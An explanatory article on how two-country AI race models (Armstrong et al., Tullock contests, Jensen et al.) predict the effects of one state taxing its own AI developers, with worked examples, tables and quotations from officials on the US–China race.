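# Taxing one country's AI developers alone: what two-country race models predict

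## What does it mean to tax one side of an AI race, and what is the objection to it?

A one-sided tax on artificial intelligence is a tax that one state puts on its own AI developers while a rival state leaves its developers untaxed. Such a tax would probably fall on what developers buy to train large models. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* names energy, chips and compute time (the hours that specialised chips spend on the work) as the most practical targets. A government might want to raise revenue, to stop taxing human workers more heavily than the machines that compete with them, or to slow AI development so that safety research has time to catch up. Whatever the motive, the tax makes AI development more expensive in the country that imposes it but not in the rival country.

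Most people have the United States and China in mind, and many describe the two countries as being in a race. Researchers have been building models of such races since at least 2013. The models use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Few of them include a national tax, but they do include prices, speeds and starting positions, and a tax on developers would change at least one of these. The models can therefore help predict a tax's effects, although those predictions are applications of the published results rather than results the papers themselves report.

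### The race

The simplest model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. We can treat two of these teams as states. Each state has a capability level, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the state with the higher score builds the AI first. With probability equal to the winner's s, the AI then works as intended. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster that is as bad for the loser as for the winner.

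Suppose one state has a capability of 1.4 and chooses s = 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.6. Its rival has a capability of only 1.2 but takes fewer precautions, choosing s = 0.5, so it scores 0.7. The rival wins, and both states face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the more careful state had won, the chance would have been 20 percent.

This model assumes a safety–speed tradeoff, in which whatever a racer puts into safety (money, chips, months) slows it down, and each unit of safety takes away one unit of speed. The tradeoff can take other forms. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it less risky. The tradeoff also need not hold for every product. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless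 they were both capable and safe. Their model has a parameter that can weaken or reverse the tradeoff.

Jensen and colleagues also use a softer rule for who wins. In their model, each side's win probability, its chance of taking the prize before its rival, equals its share of the total performance, so a side with a performance of 3 against a rival's 2 wins 60 percent of the time. Economists use the term contest function for a formula like this, which turns the two sides' efforts or arrival dates into win probabilities. Contest functions differ in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. The rule in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the side with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The share rule is much less decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International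 Technology Races*, found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. This makes sense, because a side has more reason to cut corners when a small gain in performance can decide the outcome.

A state may cut corners on safety even though a disaster would hit everybody, because it also dislikes losing to a rival whose AI works safely. Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this dislike enmity, e. They give a state a payoff of 1 for a safe victory of its own, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a safe victory by the other side. At e = 1, the state regards a safe victory by the rival as no better than a disaster. At e = 0, it gets the same payoff from a safe AI whoever builds it, so in this model it has no reason to take any risk.

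Each state then chooses its best response, the choice that serves it best given what the other side does. The model predicts the pair of choices at which neither side would want to change its own, called a Nash equilibrium. A tax on the leader, the state that is ahead in capability, also changes the situation of the laggard, the state that is behind, which may then choose differently. Everyday arguments about AI races tend to leave out this response, but nobody can work out the effect of the tax without accounting for it.

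All of this assumes that there is something to win. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and an irreversible result, from indefinite ones, in which each side only has to stay ahead of the other, as Britain and Germany tried to do with battleships before the First World War. They consider AI an indefinite race but conclude that the United States has to compete anyway, since even a short spell behind China could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, also see no finish line, but conclude that an American lead is worth having only in the way that a lead in any other competitive industry is. The models mostly assume a finish line, and how well that assumption fits the United States and China is an empirical question.

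### Where the tax comes in

A tax handicaps the taxed state in the race by reducing its speed, capability or purchasing power. This handicap enters each model in a different place.

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a one-sided tax fits most naturally as a change in the price of compute. Each side buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety, and the two sides can pay different prices. Jensen and colleagues had mainly subsidies in mind, such as cheaper rented cloud computing for one firm. A one-sided tax does the reverse, raising r for one side and leaving it unchanged for the other. If the taxed developer's budget stays the same, a 25 percent tax on compute leaves it with a fifth less compute. The developer then has to decide whether to use less for performance or for safety, and the tax itself doesn't determine that choice.

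(The United States already collects a 15 percent fee on sales of certain AI chips to China, which IPS Journal offers as a sign that a tax on AI inputs could work. In terms of the race, though, that fee points the other way. To the extent that sellers pass it on, it handicaps the rival.)

A tax can also be modelled as a slower pace of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), developers divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research, and a slower developer is one that puts a smaller share into capability research. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a developer that devotes half its compute to capability research needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving that share lengthens the time to 22.1 months, far less than double, because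 the model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does and that twice the research compute raises the pace by only about 40 percent. Neither number is measured from a real developer. If developers responded to a tax by cutting the share of compute they put into capability research, the delay would follow this pattern. A tax that held up the building of data centres would also slow the growth of compute, so the delay would be longer.

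Finally, a tax can take away a head start, which in *Racing to the Precipice* means lowering a state's capability, c. If a tax reduces the capability of the state in the earlier example from 1.4 to 1.2, the state can keep its old score of 0.6 only by lowering its precautions from 0.8 to 0.6. Its chance of causing a disaster if it wins then doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If it leaves its precautions alone, its score drops to 0.4 and it needs a much slower rival to win. Opponents of one-sided taxes can object to either outcome.

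### The objection

The objection is roughly that a tax slows developers in the state that imposes it but not those in the other state, which makes the other state more likely to reach the decisive capability first. Because that state declined to restrain its developers, the most powerful AI in the world would then belong to the less careful of the two. The taxing state would lose the race without making the world safer, and might make it less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the core of the objection, which is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program.

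American officials often make this case. "Whoever wins SI, wins," President Trump told reporters in November 2026. SI, or Super Intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. He was warning against any slowdown in building data centres in the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026). At the same news conference, he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build their data centres overseas. That would also be a state taxing its own industry, but its purpose is to keep computing power at home and out of China's reach.

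Arbel and Tokson, who reject the whole idea of an AI race, have collected similar earlier statements. Vice President Vance worried that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, wanted to outrace China in innovation and spare developers European-style regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also warned that a United States that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth went furthest, wanting the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people it is supposed to serve.

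AI executives tend to make a more guarded version of the argument. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. But he also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thinks any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft of models. Anthropic likewise urges America and its allies, in an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

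Amodei proposes slowing American developers and holding Chinese ones back at the same time, so his plan is not a one-sided handicap. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. In the models, these goals are compatible if Chinese developers are slowed more than American ones, but that requires export controls to work.

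These people were talking about pauses, regulation and slower construction, not a tax on AI developers. The same objection would apply to a tax that slowed developers down. Even IPS Journal, which favours taxing AI, acknowledges that policymakers do not want to lose ground in the race.

Most of them were also talking about losing the race, not about disaster. Hegseth is the exception, because he weighed one against the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how such weighing could lead officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. It helps to separate the two fears because a tax can make one come true without the other.

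### The objection in numbers

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the papers. It assumes, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it adds a one-sided tax.

Let p be the taxed state's win probability. Let d1 be the chance that the taxed state causes a disaster if it wins, and d2 the chance that the rival does so if the rival wins. The disaster risk, meaning the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, is then

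R = p·d1 + (1 − p)·d2

Suppose the race is even, with p = 0.5, and the taxed state is fairly careful (d1 = 0.10) while its rival is less careful (d2 = 0.30). The disaster risk is 0.05 + 0.15, or 20 percent. If a tax lowers p to 0.4 without changing how careful either state is, the risk becomes 0.04 + 0.18, or 22 percent. The objection is correct in this example, since the tax raises the risk by two percentage points.

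Those two points are the winner effect, the change in disaster risk that comes only from a change in who is likely to win. It equals the change in p multiplied by the difference d1 − d2, or −0.1 × −0.2 = 0.02. The objection takes the difference between d1 and d2 for granted. If the two states were equally careful, the winner effect would be zero. If the taxed state were the less careful one (d1 = 0.30 and d2 = 0.10), the same tax would lower the risk from 20 to 18 percent.

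So far d1 and d2 have stayed fixed, but they are largely the result of choices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and objects to picturing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If so, a tax can also change the disaster risk through a care effect, meaning a change in how careful each side is. A rival that feels less threatened might take more care, or it might take less, for instance if victory suddenly comes within its reach.

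Write p′, d1′ and d2′ for the values after the tax. The whole change in risk is

R′ − R = (p′ − p)(d1 − d2) + p′(d1′ − d1) + (1 − p′)(d2′ − d2)

where the opening term is the winner effect, the middle term is the taxed state's care effect and the last term is the rival's. (The split depends a little on bookkeeping. One could measure the winner effect at the new levels of care, which would shift something from one term to another. The total would not budge.)

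To cancel the winner effect, the rival would have to become careful enough to produce a care effect of −0.02. Since 1 − p′ is 0.6, d2 must fall by about 0.033, from 0.30 to roughly 0.267. That is a reduction of one ninth, which does not seem hard to achieve. The taxed state's developers could also cancel the winner effect themselves. If they used the slower pace to halve their own d1 to 0.05, the risk would be 0.02 + 0.18, which is 20 percent again.

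The tax can also raise the risk in a way that the objection does not cover. Suppose the taxed state cuts enough corners to keep p at 0.5, and this doubles d1 to 0.20. The rival is no more likely to win, so the winner effect is zero, but the risk still rises from 20 to 25 percent.

A lower disaster risk is not the same thing as a better result for the state that levies the tax. With the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice*, that state expects

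p(1 − d1) + (1 − p)(1 − d2)(1 − e)

which counts a safe victory in full and a safe defeat at a discount that depends on enmity. (The formula leaves out the tax revenue and whatever the state spends on the race.) Say the rival responds strongly to the tax and d2 falls all the way to 0.20:

| Case | p | d1 | d2 | Disaster risk | Payoff at e = 0.6 | Payoff at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.590 | 0.730 |
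| Tax, nobody's care changes | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 22% | 0.528 | 0.696 |
| Tax, rival slightly more careful | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.267 | 20% | 0.536 | 0.712 |
| Tax, rival much more careful | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.552 | 0.744 |

In the bottom row, the disaster risk has dropped from 20 to 16 percent. A state with an enmity of 0.2 is better off with the tax, at 0.744 against 0.730 without it, while a state with an enmity of 0.6 is worse off, at 0.552 against 0.590. The break-even enmity is about 0.31. Any state that minds losing more than that is worse off with the tax, even though a catastrophe has become less likely for everyone, including that state.

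This seems to be a fair description of where many of the officials stand. Someone who speaks of enslavement by Chinese AI presumably has an e well above 0.31. Opposition to a one-sided tax is perfectly consistent on those values, quite apart from what the tax does to the disaster risk. But it follows that such opposition, however sincere, is no evidence that the tax would make a disaster more likely. (Whether a government might gain from taxing its own developers once revenue and the rival's reactions enter the account is a further question.)

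### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The formula for R assumed that a state has to win the race before it can do any damage. That assumption fits a disaster that begins when someone switches on the first very powerful system, but not an accident in a laboratory two months behind, because a system that escapes control there can do harm even though the state has not won.

Jensen and colleagues work with both assumptions. Their base case is the one in which each side carries its own risk whoever wins, so that a safe outcome requires both sides to avoid a disaster. If d1 and d2 now stand for each side's chance of causing a disaster regardless of the result, the disaster risk is

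R = 1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2)

and p has vanished from the formula. There is no winner effect. With d1 = 0.10 and d2 = 0.30 the risk is 37 percent, whether the taxed state has an even chance of winning or almost none. A tax that changed only the odds of winning would leave the danger exactly where it was. The taxing state would still have lost something it values, so the complaint about losing survives. The complaint about handing the future to a less careful rival does not, at least as a claim about disaster risk, because the less careful rival was just as dangerous when it was losing.

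The rival's care matters more under this assumption. If d2 falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the risk drops nine percentage points, from 37 to 28 percent. With the same numbers, the care effect is six points when only the winner can cause a disaster. Even the high-enmity state can now gain from the tax. Its payoff is (1 − R) multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)e. At e = 0.6, this rises from 0.441 before the tax to 0.461 after it, although the state's win probability still falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the winner-only case, the same response by the rival left that state worse off.

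Not every model fits one of these two formulas. *To regulate or not* (2019) studies when developers in a race follow safety rules. In its model, developers who ignore the rules move faster and save the cost of compliance, but they risk a disaster in which they lose their gains while their competitors carry on. A careless rival would then be mostly a danger to itself, and the worry about a shared catastrophe would not arise.

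In the two-country model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, danger builds up each month in both countries while the race lasts. In the baseline version, the danger from both ends when either country completes the takeoff. The total danger depends on how long each country spends at dangerous levels of capability before then, and on how much it has learned about safety while at those levels. Which country wins doesn't matter in itself. A tax on the leader can change the total even if the leader still wins, because it gives the follower time to reach those levels too.

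## How much does the tax cut the taxed state's chance of winning, and how hard does the rival then race?

In the worked example above, a tax lowered the taxed state's win probability from 0.5 to 0.4, but the example didn't explain the size of that drop. To calculate it from the size of the tax, we need a model in which each side decides how hard to race. The simplest is the Tullock contest. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described two people bidding for a political favour, where a higher bid improves a bidder's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, and neither gets the bid back. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) says his formula has since become standard. *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* (Baik, 1994) lists firms spending on research to win a patent as an example of such a contest, and two states racing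 to build powerful AI are in a similar position.

### Equal spending, unequal effort

Suppose the prize is worth V to each state. State 1 chooses an effort x1, which costs it c1 per unit, and its rival chooses x2 at a cost of c2 per unit. Effort here means speed, or anything that buys speed, such as compute and engineers. State 1's win probability is its share of the total effort, x1/(x1 + x2), so its expected payoff is

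V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1

State 1 does best to keep adding effort until one more unit adds only as much to its expected prize as it costs. The rival does the same. This gives two conditions:

V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1 and V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing one by the other gives c1·x1 = c2·x2. In other words, both states spend the same amount of money, but the state with the lower unit cost gets more effort for it. The rest follows from a little algebra:

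- State 1's win probability is p1 = c2/(c1 + c2).
- Total effort is x1 + x2 = V/(c1 + c2).
- The rival's effort is x2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)².

None of these formulas contains a tax, but a one-sided tax on developers would raise c1 and leave c2 alone. State 1's odds of winning, p1/(1 − p1), are simply c2/c1, so a tax that raises its unit cost by half divides its odds by 1.5 wherever it starts. An even race becomes a 40 percent chance, which happens to be the drop in the earlier example. A 10 percent rise in unit cost takes an even race to 47.6 percent. (The rise in unit cost is usually smaller than the tax rate. If compute made up half the cost of racing, it would take a 20 percent tax on compute to raise c1 by 10 percent.)

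With V = 1 and c2 = 1, the formulas give the following:

| Taxed state's unit cost, c1 | Its win probability, p1 | Its effort, x1 | Rival's effort, x2 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.571 | 0.327 | 0.245 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |

Total effort falls all the way down the table, so the tax always slows the race as a whole. The rival's effort rises while the taxed state is ahead, peaks when the two are level, and then falls. The tax therefore makes the rival race harder if the taxed state is leading, but lets it ease off if the taxed state is already behind.

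This happens because the rival gains most from extra effort when the race is close. Against a much faster opponent, the rival gains little by trying harder, so it spends little. If a tax then slows that opponent, the rival has a realistic chance of winning and extra effort becomes worthwhile. Once the rival has pulled ahead, it can keep a good chance of winning with less effort than before.

At exact parity these two tendencies cancel out, so a small tax leaves the rival's effort almost unchanged. A 10 percent rise in c1 lowers the rival's effort from 0.25 to 0.2494 and the taxed state's to 0.227. Even a 50 percent rise lowers the rival's effort by only 4 percent. The taxed state's effort falls by 36 percent, although it spends almost as much money as before (0.24 instead of 0.25).

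The rival's reaction also changes the taxed state's chance of winning. When a leader's unit cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, its win probability would fall from 66.7 to 59.2 percent if the rival did not react, but it falls to 57.1 percent because the rival tries harder. The reaction helps a taxed state that starts behind. When its unit cost rises from 1.33 to 2, its win probability would fall from 42.9 to 30.0 percent if the rival did not react, but it falls only to 33.3 percent because the rival eases off. In these cases, the reaction changes the win probability by two or three percentage points, which is less than the direct effect of the tax.

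The published work behind this pattern mostly concerns how much each side values the prize, not its cost of effort. The two are equivalent here, since a state with a unit cost of 1.5 and a prize of V makes the same choices as one with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of V/1.5. A tax therefore makes a state race as though it valued the prize less. Baik found that as one player values the prize more, the opponent exerts more effort until the contest is even and less after that. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that a higher valuation by the underdog makes both players try harder, while a higher valuation by the favourite discourages the underdog. A tax reverses these effects, so taxing the underdog makes both sides try less and taxing the favourite makes the underdog try harder, as the two halves of the table show.

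Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, doubt that inequality between the players generally reduces effort. One of their examples uses a different contest function, in which each side's advantage multiplies its own effort and shrinks the effect of the other's. If state 1 has only 90 percent of its rival's ability in that contest, its effort falls from 1 to 0.9 and the rival's rises from 1 to 1.11. The rival never reduces its effort, however far ahead it gets. The prediction that a rival reduces its effort once it has overtaken the taxed state therefore depends on the contest function, and it deserves less confidence than the prediction that the taxed state becomes less likely to win.

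### Favourites, underdogs and who moves first

The table assumes that both states choose their effort at the same time. But a government usually announces a tax before it takes effect, so the tax is more like a first move that the rival can see and adjust to.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied what a player gains by committing to a level of effort before the other player chooses. He found that the favourite, the player more likely to win, commits to more effort than it would if both chose at the same time, because seeing that effort discourages the underdog. An underdog that commits first chooses less effort, because the favourite relaxes when it sees a weaker threat.

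Under the formulas above, a favourite with a unit cost of 0.75 against its rival's 1 raises its effort from 0.327 to 0.444 when it moves first. The rival cuts its own effort from 0.245 to 0.222, and the favourite's win probability rises from 57 to 67 percent. An underdog with a unit cost of 2 instead lowers its effort from 0.111 to 0.063 when it moves first, and the rival cuts its own from 0.222 to 0.188. The underdog's win probability falls from 33 to 25 percent, but it saves enough money that its expected payoff rises from 0.111 to 0.125.

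A tax on developers commits a state to less effort than it would otherwise choose. If the state is behind, the tax at least moves it in the direction that Dixit's underdog would choose. If the state is ahead, it gives up the chance to discourage its rival and encourages the rival to try harder. The tax is therefore a much worse first move for a leader than for a laggard, if the state cares only about winning while spending little.

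Leininger showed in 1993 that if the two players can choose who goes first, the weaker one moves first and the stronger one waits. Total spending is then lower than when both move at once, according to the summary of his result in *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994). Baik reached a similar conclusion for lopsided contests, but found that the order of moves does not affect effort when the contest is even.

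Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested Dixit's prediction with real players and found partial support. Favourites who moved first did overcommit, and underdogs often chose the best response to what they saw. As a result, the players used up significantly more of the prize than they would have in the simultaneous equilibrium. The experiment did not include a tax, but it suggests that people respond to an opponent's opening move, at least when they can see it clearly.

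### How much a small advantage counts

So far, win probability has equalled a side's share of effort. The more general version of the contest raises each effort to a power r before taking shares:

p1 = x1^r/(x1^r + x2^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive effort is. At r = 1, each side's chance of winning is again its share of total effort. A side with twice its rival's effort has odds of less than 2 to 1 when r is below 1, and more than 2 to 1 when r is above 1. Both states still spend equal amounts of money in equilibrium, and state 1's odds become (c2/c1)^r.

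The table shows the effect of a tax that raises one side's unit cost by 50 percent, starting from equal costs, again with V = 1 and c2 = 1. The last column uses the earlier disaster formula, with a careful taxed state (d1 = 0.10) and a less careful rival (d2 = 0.30).

| Exponent r | Taxed state's win probability | Rival's effort before the tax | Rival's effort after the tax | Winner effect on disaster risk |
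|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.124 | +1.0 point |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | +2.0 points |
| 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.323 | +2.8 points |

The objection to one-sided taxes is strongest in a decisive race, because the same tax cuts the taxed state's chance of winning by almost three times as much at r = 1.4 as at r = 0.5. The rival also eases off more when r is high, though it was racing much harder to begin with.

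The last column holds d1 and d2 fixed because this contest gives us no way to do anything else. The only thing a state chooses is effort, which means speed, and it cannot buy safety separately. If the rival lowers its effort from 0.25 to 0.24, it has some money left over, but the model does not determine whether it spends that money on safety research or on something unrelated to AI. It would be a mistake to read the falling effort in the table as rising care. (The contest also has no calendar, so it cannot represent a rival that arrives six months late.)

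The taxed state's chance also depends on whether the exponent applies to speed or to compute. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that if costs are proportional to effort raised to the power γ, a contest with exponent R is equivalent to one with constant unit costs and exponent R/γ. In AI, each further gain in speed plausibly costs more than the last. Gan, for instance, assumes that doubling research compute raises the pace of progress by 40 percent, which implies a γ of about 2. An exponent of 1.4 on speed is then equivalent to an exponent of only 0.7 on compute. A tax that made compute 50 percent more expensive would leave the taxed state with a 43 percent chance of winning, compared with 36 percent if the exponent of 1.4 applied to compute directly.

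### When the race has no settled outcome

The calculation fails when the exponent r is too high. It solves for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each side picks one level of effort and sticks to it. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, proved that such an equilibrium exists only if r is at most 1 divided by the favourite's win probability.

The condition comes from the weaker side's payoff, V·p1·(1 − r·p2), where p2 is the rival's win probability. If r·p2 is greater than 1, the payoff is negative and the weaker state would do better to drop out. But if it drops out, the rival cuts its effort to almost nothing. A modest effort then gives the weaker state a good chance of winning, so it comes back in and the rival has to raise its effort again. There is therefore no pair of efforts that neither side would want to change.

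In an even race, the favourite's win probability is one half and the limit on the exponent r is 2. A tax that raises one side's unit cost by 50 percent lowers the limit to about 1.54. An even race with an exponent of 1.8 therefore has a settled outcome before the tax but not after it. For any exponent above 1, a large enough cost gap rules out a settled outcome.

The remaining possibility is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses its effort at random, with probabilities set so that the opponent cannot exploit a predictable choice. Baye and colleagues showed that two equal players have such an equilibrium when the exponent r is above 2 and they bid in whole units. On average, their combined spending in this equilibrium never exceeds the value of the prize. The researchers applied this result to an experiment by Millner and Pratt with a prize of $8. At an exponent of 3, the ordinary formula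 predicts that each player will spend $6, for a total of one and a half times the prize. The players spent an average of $3.34 each. At an exponent of 1, where the formula is valid, it predicts $2 each, and the players spent an average of $2.24.

Under a one-sided tax, the win probability therefore changes smoothly with the tax only in races that are not too decisive.

### Do weaker players give up?

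All of this supposes that the two sides calculate correctly. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested how people behave in the simple contest with r = 1, using 192 participants at the Technical University of Munich. In each of 30 rounds, the computer matched the participants in pairs and gave each of them 600 points, which they could spend on lottery tickets. The winner got a prize of 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points in the last ten. (A point was worth one cent, so the larger prize was €10.)

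In half of the sessions, every player received one ticket per point. In the other half, one player in each pair received two tickets per point, which halved that player's cost per ticket. Both players should then spend about 11 percent less than in an even contest, 222 points instead of 250 for the larger prize.

For that prize, players in even contests spent an average of 260.3 points in the later rounds of each phase. Disadvantaged players spent 191.2 points, or 26.5 percent less, a far larger reduction than predicted. Advantaged players spent 259.0 points, almost the same as players in even contests. With the small prize, disadvantaged players spent 10.4 percent less than players in even contests, but the difference was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for players' personal characteristics. Advantaged players' spending again hardly changed.

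If states behaved like these players, a one-sided tax would cost the taxed state more than the formulas suggest. A tax that doubled its unit cost from parity should leave it with a 33 percent chance of winning. At the average spending in the experiment, it would have about 27 percent, because it becomes discouraged while its rival carries on at full speed. A tax that took away a leader's two-to-one advantage would also provoke a bigger reaction. The rival's spending should rise by 12.5 percent as the race becomes even, but the difference between the disadvantaged players and those in even contests was 36 percent. (This compares different groups of people. The experiment never imposed a handicap on one player in the middle of a contest and watched the other respond.)

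March and Sahm suggest that advantaged players feel they ought to win, and that the prospect of disappointment keeps them from cutting back. The same seems plausible for a government with a technological lead, though students playing for ten euros are weak evidence about governments.

Inexperience may also explain some of the discouragement. Once their abilities and the prize had been set, disadvantaged players spent an average of 155.0 points in the first three high-prize rounds and 230.3 in the last three. By then, the gap between them and the players in even contests, who spent 256.2, was close to what the theory predicts. The advantaged players still showed no sign of easing off.

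Other experiments had similar results at moderate handicaps, according to March and Sahm's review. Rockenbach and Waligora found that players with a two-to-one cost advantage kept up their effort while their opponents cut back. At four to one, both sides cut back, so the rival may race less hard if the handicap is severe enough. Fonseca found that both sides made less effort at a ratio of seven to three, but his participants were competing for a prize of only 20 pence.

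The evidence from sport is mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence lowered other competitors' performance in golf and chess but raised it in sprinting and swimming. Giebe and Gürtler's *Player strength and effort in contests* argues on theoretical grounds that weaker players sometimes compensate for lower ability by trying harder, contrary to what most contest models predict. If a taxed developer similarly responded by using its compute more efficiently, its chance of winning would fall by less than the table indicates.

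People also tend to overspend in contests generally. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed many experiments and found that spending exceeded the equilibrium prediction by a median of 72 percent. One explanation he discusses is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. If both states overspend by the same proportion, the win probabilities in the tables stay the same, but both race considerably harder than the formulas predict, with or without the tax.

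## Does a rival with a longer lead take more care?

In the contest above, states could choose only their speed, so a rival could slow down without becoming more careful. The model of Armstrong and colleagues includes precautions, and in it a rival takes more care as its lead grows. The taxed state does too, so a tax on a state that is ahead first makes the race more dangerous by shrinking its lead, then makes it safer as the rival's lead grows.

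### How safe the leader can afford to be

As before, the side with the higher score (capability minus precautions) wins. If the winner's precautions are s, its expected payoff is s and the loser's is (1 − e)s, where e is the loser's enmity.

Suppose both states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses precautions of s, the laggard can still win by choosing slightly less than s − L. That gives it a payoff of about s − L, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if

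s − L > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L/e

When the lead (L) is 0.3 and the enmity (e) is 0.5, a laggard can beat a leader that chooses precautions of 0.8 by choosing 0.5. Its payoff is then 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it loses. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the laggard gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to overtake. The leader can therefore take precautions of up to L/e, with a maximum of 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake.

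This matches the equilibrium in the paper. Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain the same result as a limiting case of their more general model, and they also work out the laggard's precautions, which are 1 − e times the leader's. In the example, the laggard chooses 0.3. That brings its score level with the leader's, so the leader would lose if it added any more precautions. (The leader has to win ties for this to work.)

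There are other equilibria. For example, if the laggard took no precautions, the leader could win with precautions of at most 0.3, and the laggard would gain nothing by changing its choice. The equilibria range from L to L/e, which is the safest and the one both states prefer. At either end of the range, a longer lead means a safer winner.

### Taxing the leader and taxing the laggard

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a tax, but we can again represent one by subtracting its handicap from the taxed state's capability. If taking full precautions would delay a state by ten months, a lead of 0.3 equals three months.

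With an enmity of 0.5 on both sides, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses precautions of 0.6, and the disaster risk is 40 percent. A handicap of 0.2 shrinks the lead to 0.1 and the winner's precautions to 0.2, so the risk doubles to 80 percent. A handicap of 0.3 makes the race even, so neither side takes any precautions and disaster is certain. A handicap of 0.5 puts the rival ahead by 0.2. The rival wins with precautions of 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent.

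With the smallest of these handicaps, the taxed state still wins, so there is no winner effect. All of the added risk comes from the taxed state cutting corners because its rival is now closer. Opponents of a one-sided tax would be right that it raises the risk here, but this isn't the reason they give.

With the handicap of 0.5, the rival wins. As the laggard, it took precautions of 0.3, compared with the leader's 0.6, so the winner effect adds 30 percentage points to the risk. Once it is less threatened, the rival raises its precautions to 0.4, which takes 10 points off but still leaves a net increase of 20 points.

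To take as much care as the taxed state did before the tax, the rival would need a lead as long as the one that state gave up. With an original lead of 0.3, a handicap of 0.6 puts the rival ahead by 0.3 and returns the risk to 40 percent, and a handicap of 0.8 reduces the risk to zero. With equal enmity, a tax on the leader therefore makes the race safer only if the handicap is more than twice the original lead.

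If the taxed state is already behind, the tax makes the race safer from the start. A handicap of 0.2 on the laggard lengthens the lead from 0.3 to 0.5, which allows the leader to take complete precautions. A tax also makes an even race safer, because a handicap on either side lets the other take some precautions. Whether a one-sided tax is dangerous therefore depends largely on who is ahead and by how much.

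### A hostile rival is most dangerous when it is close behind

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned different enmities only as a possible refinement. But the derivation above depends only on the laggard's enmity, because only the laggard is deciding whether to overtake. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, whatever its own enmity. If the two states' enmities differ, the winner's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the loser's enmity.

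The table applies this to a taxed state that starts 0.3 ahead.

| Handicap | Who is ahead after the tax | Winner's precautions, both enmities 0.5 | Rival's enmity 0.9, taxed state's 0.3 | Rival's enmity 0.3, taxed state's 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Taxed state, by 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | Taxed state, by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Rival, by 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
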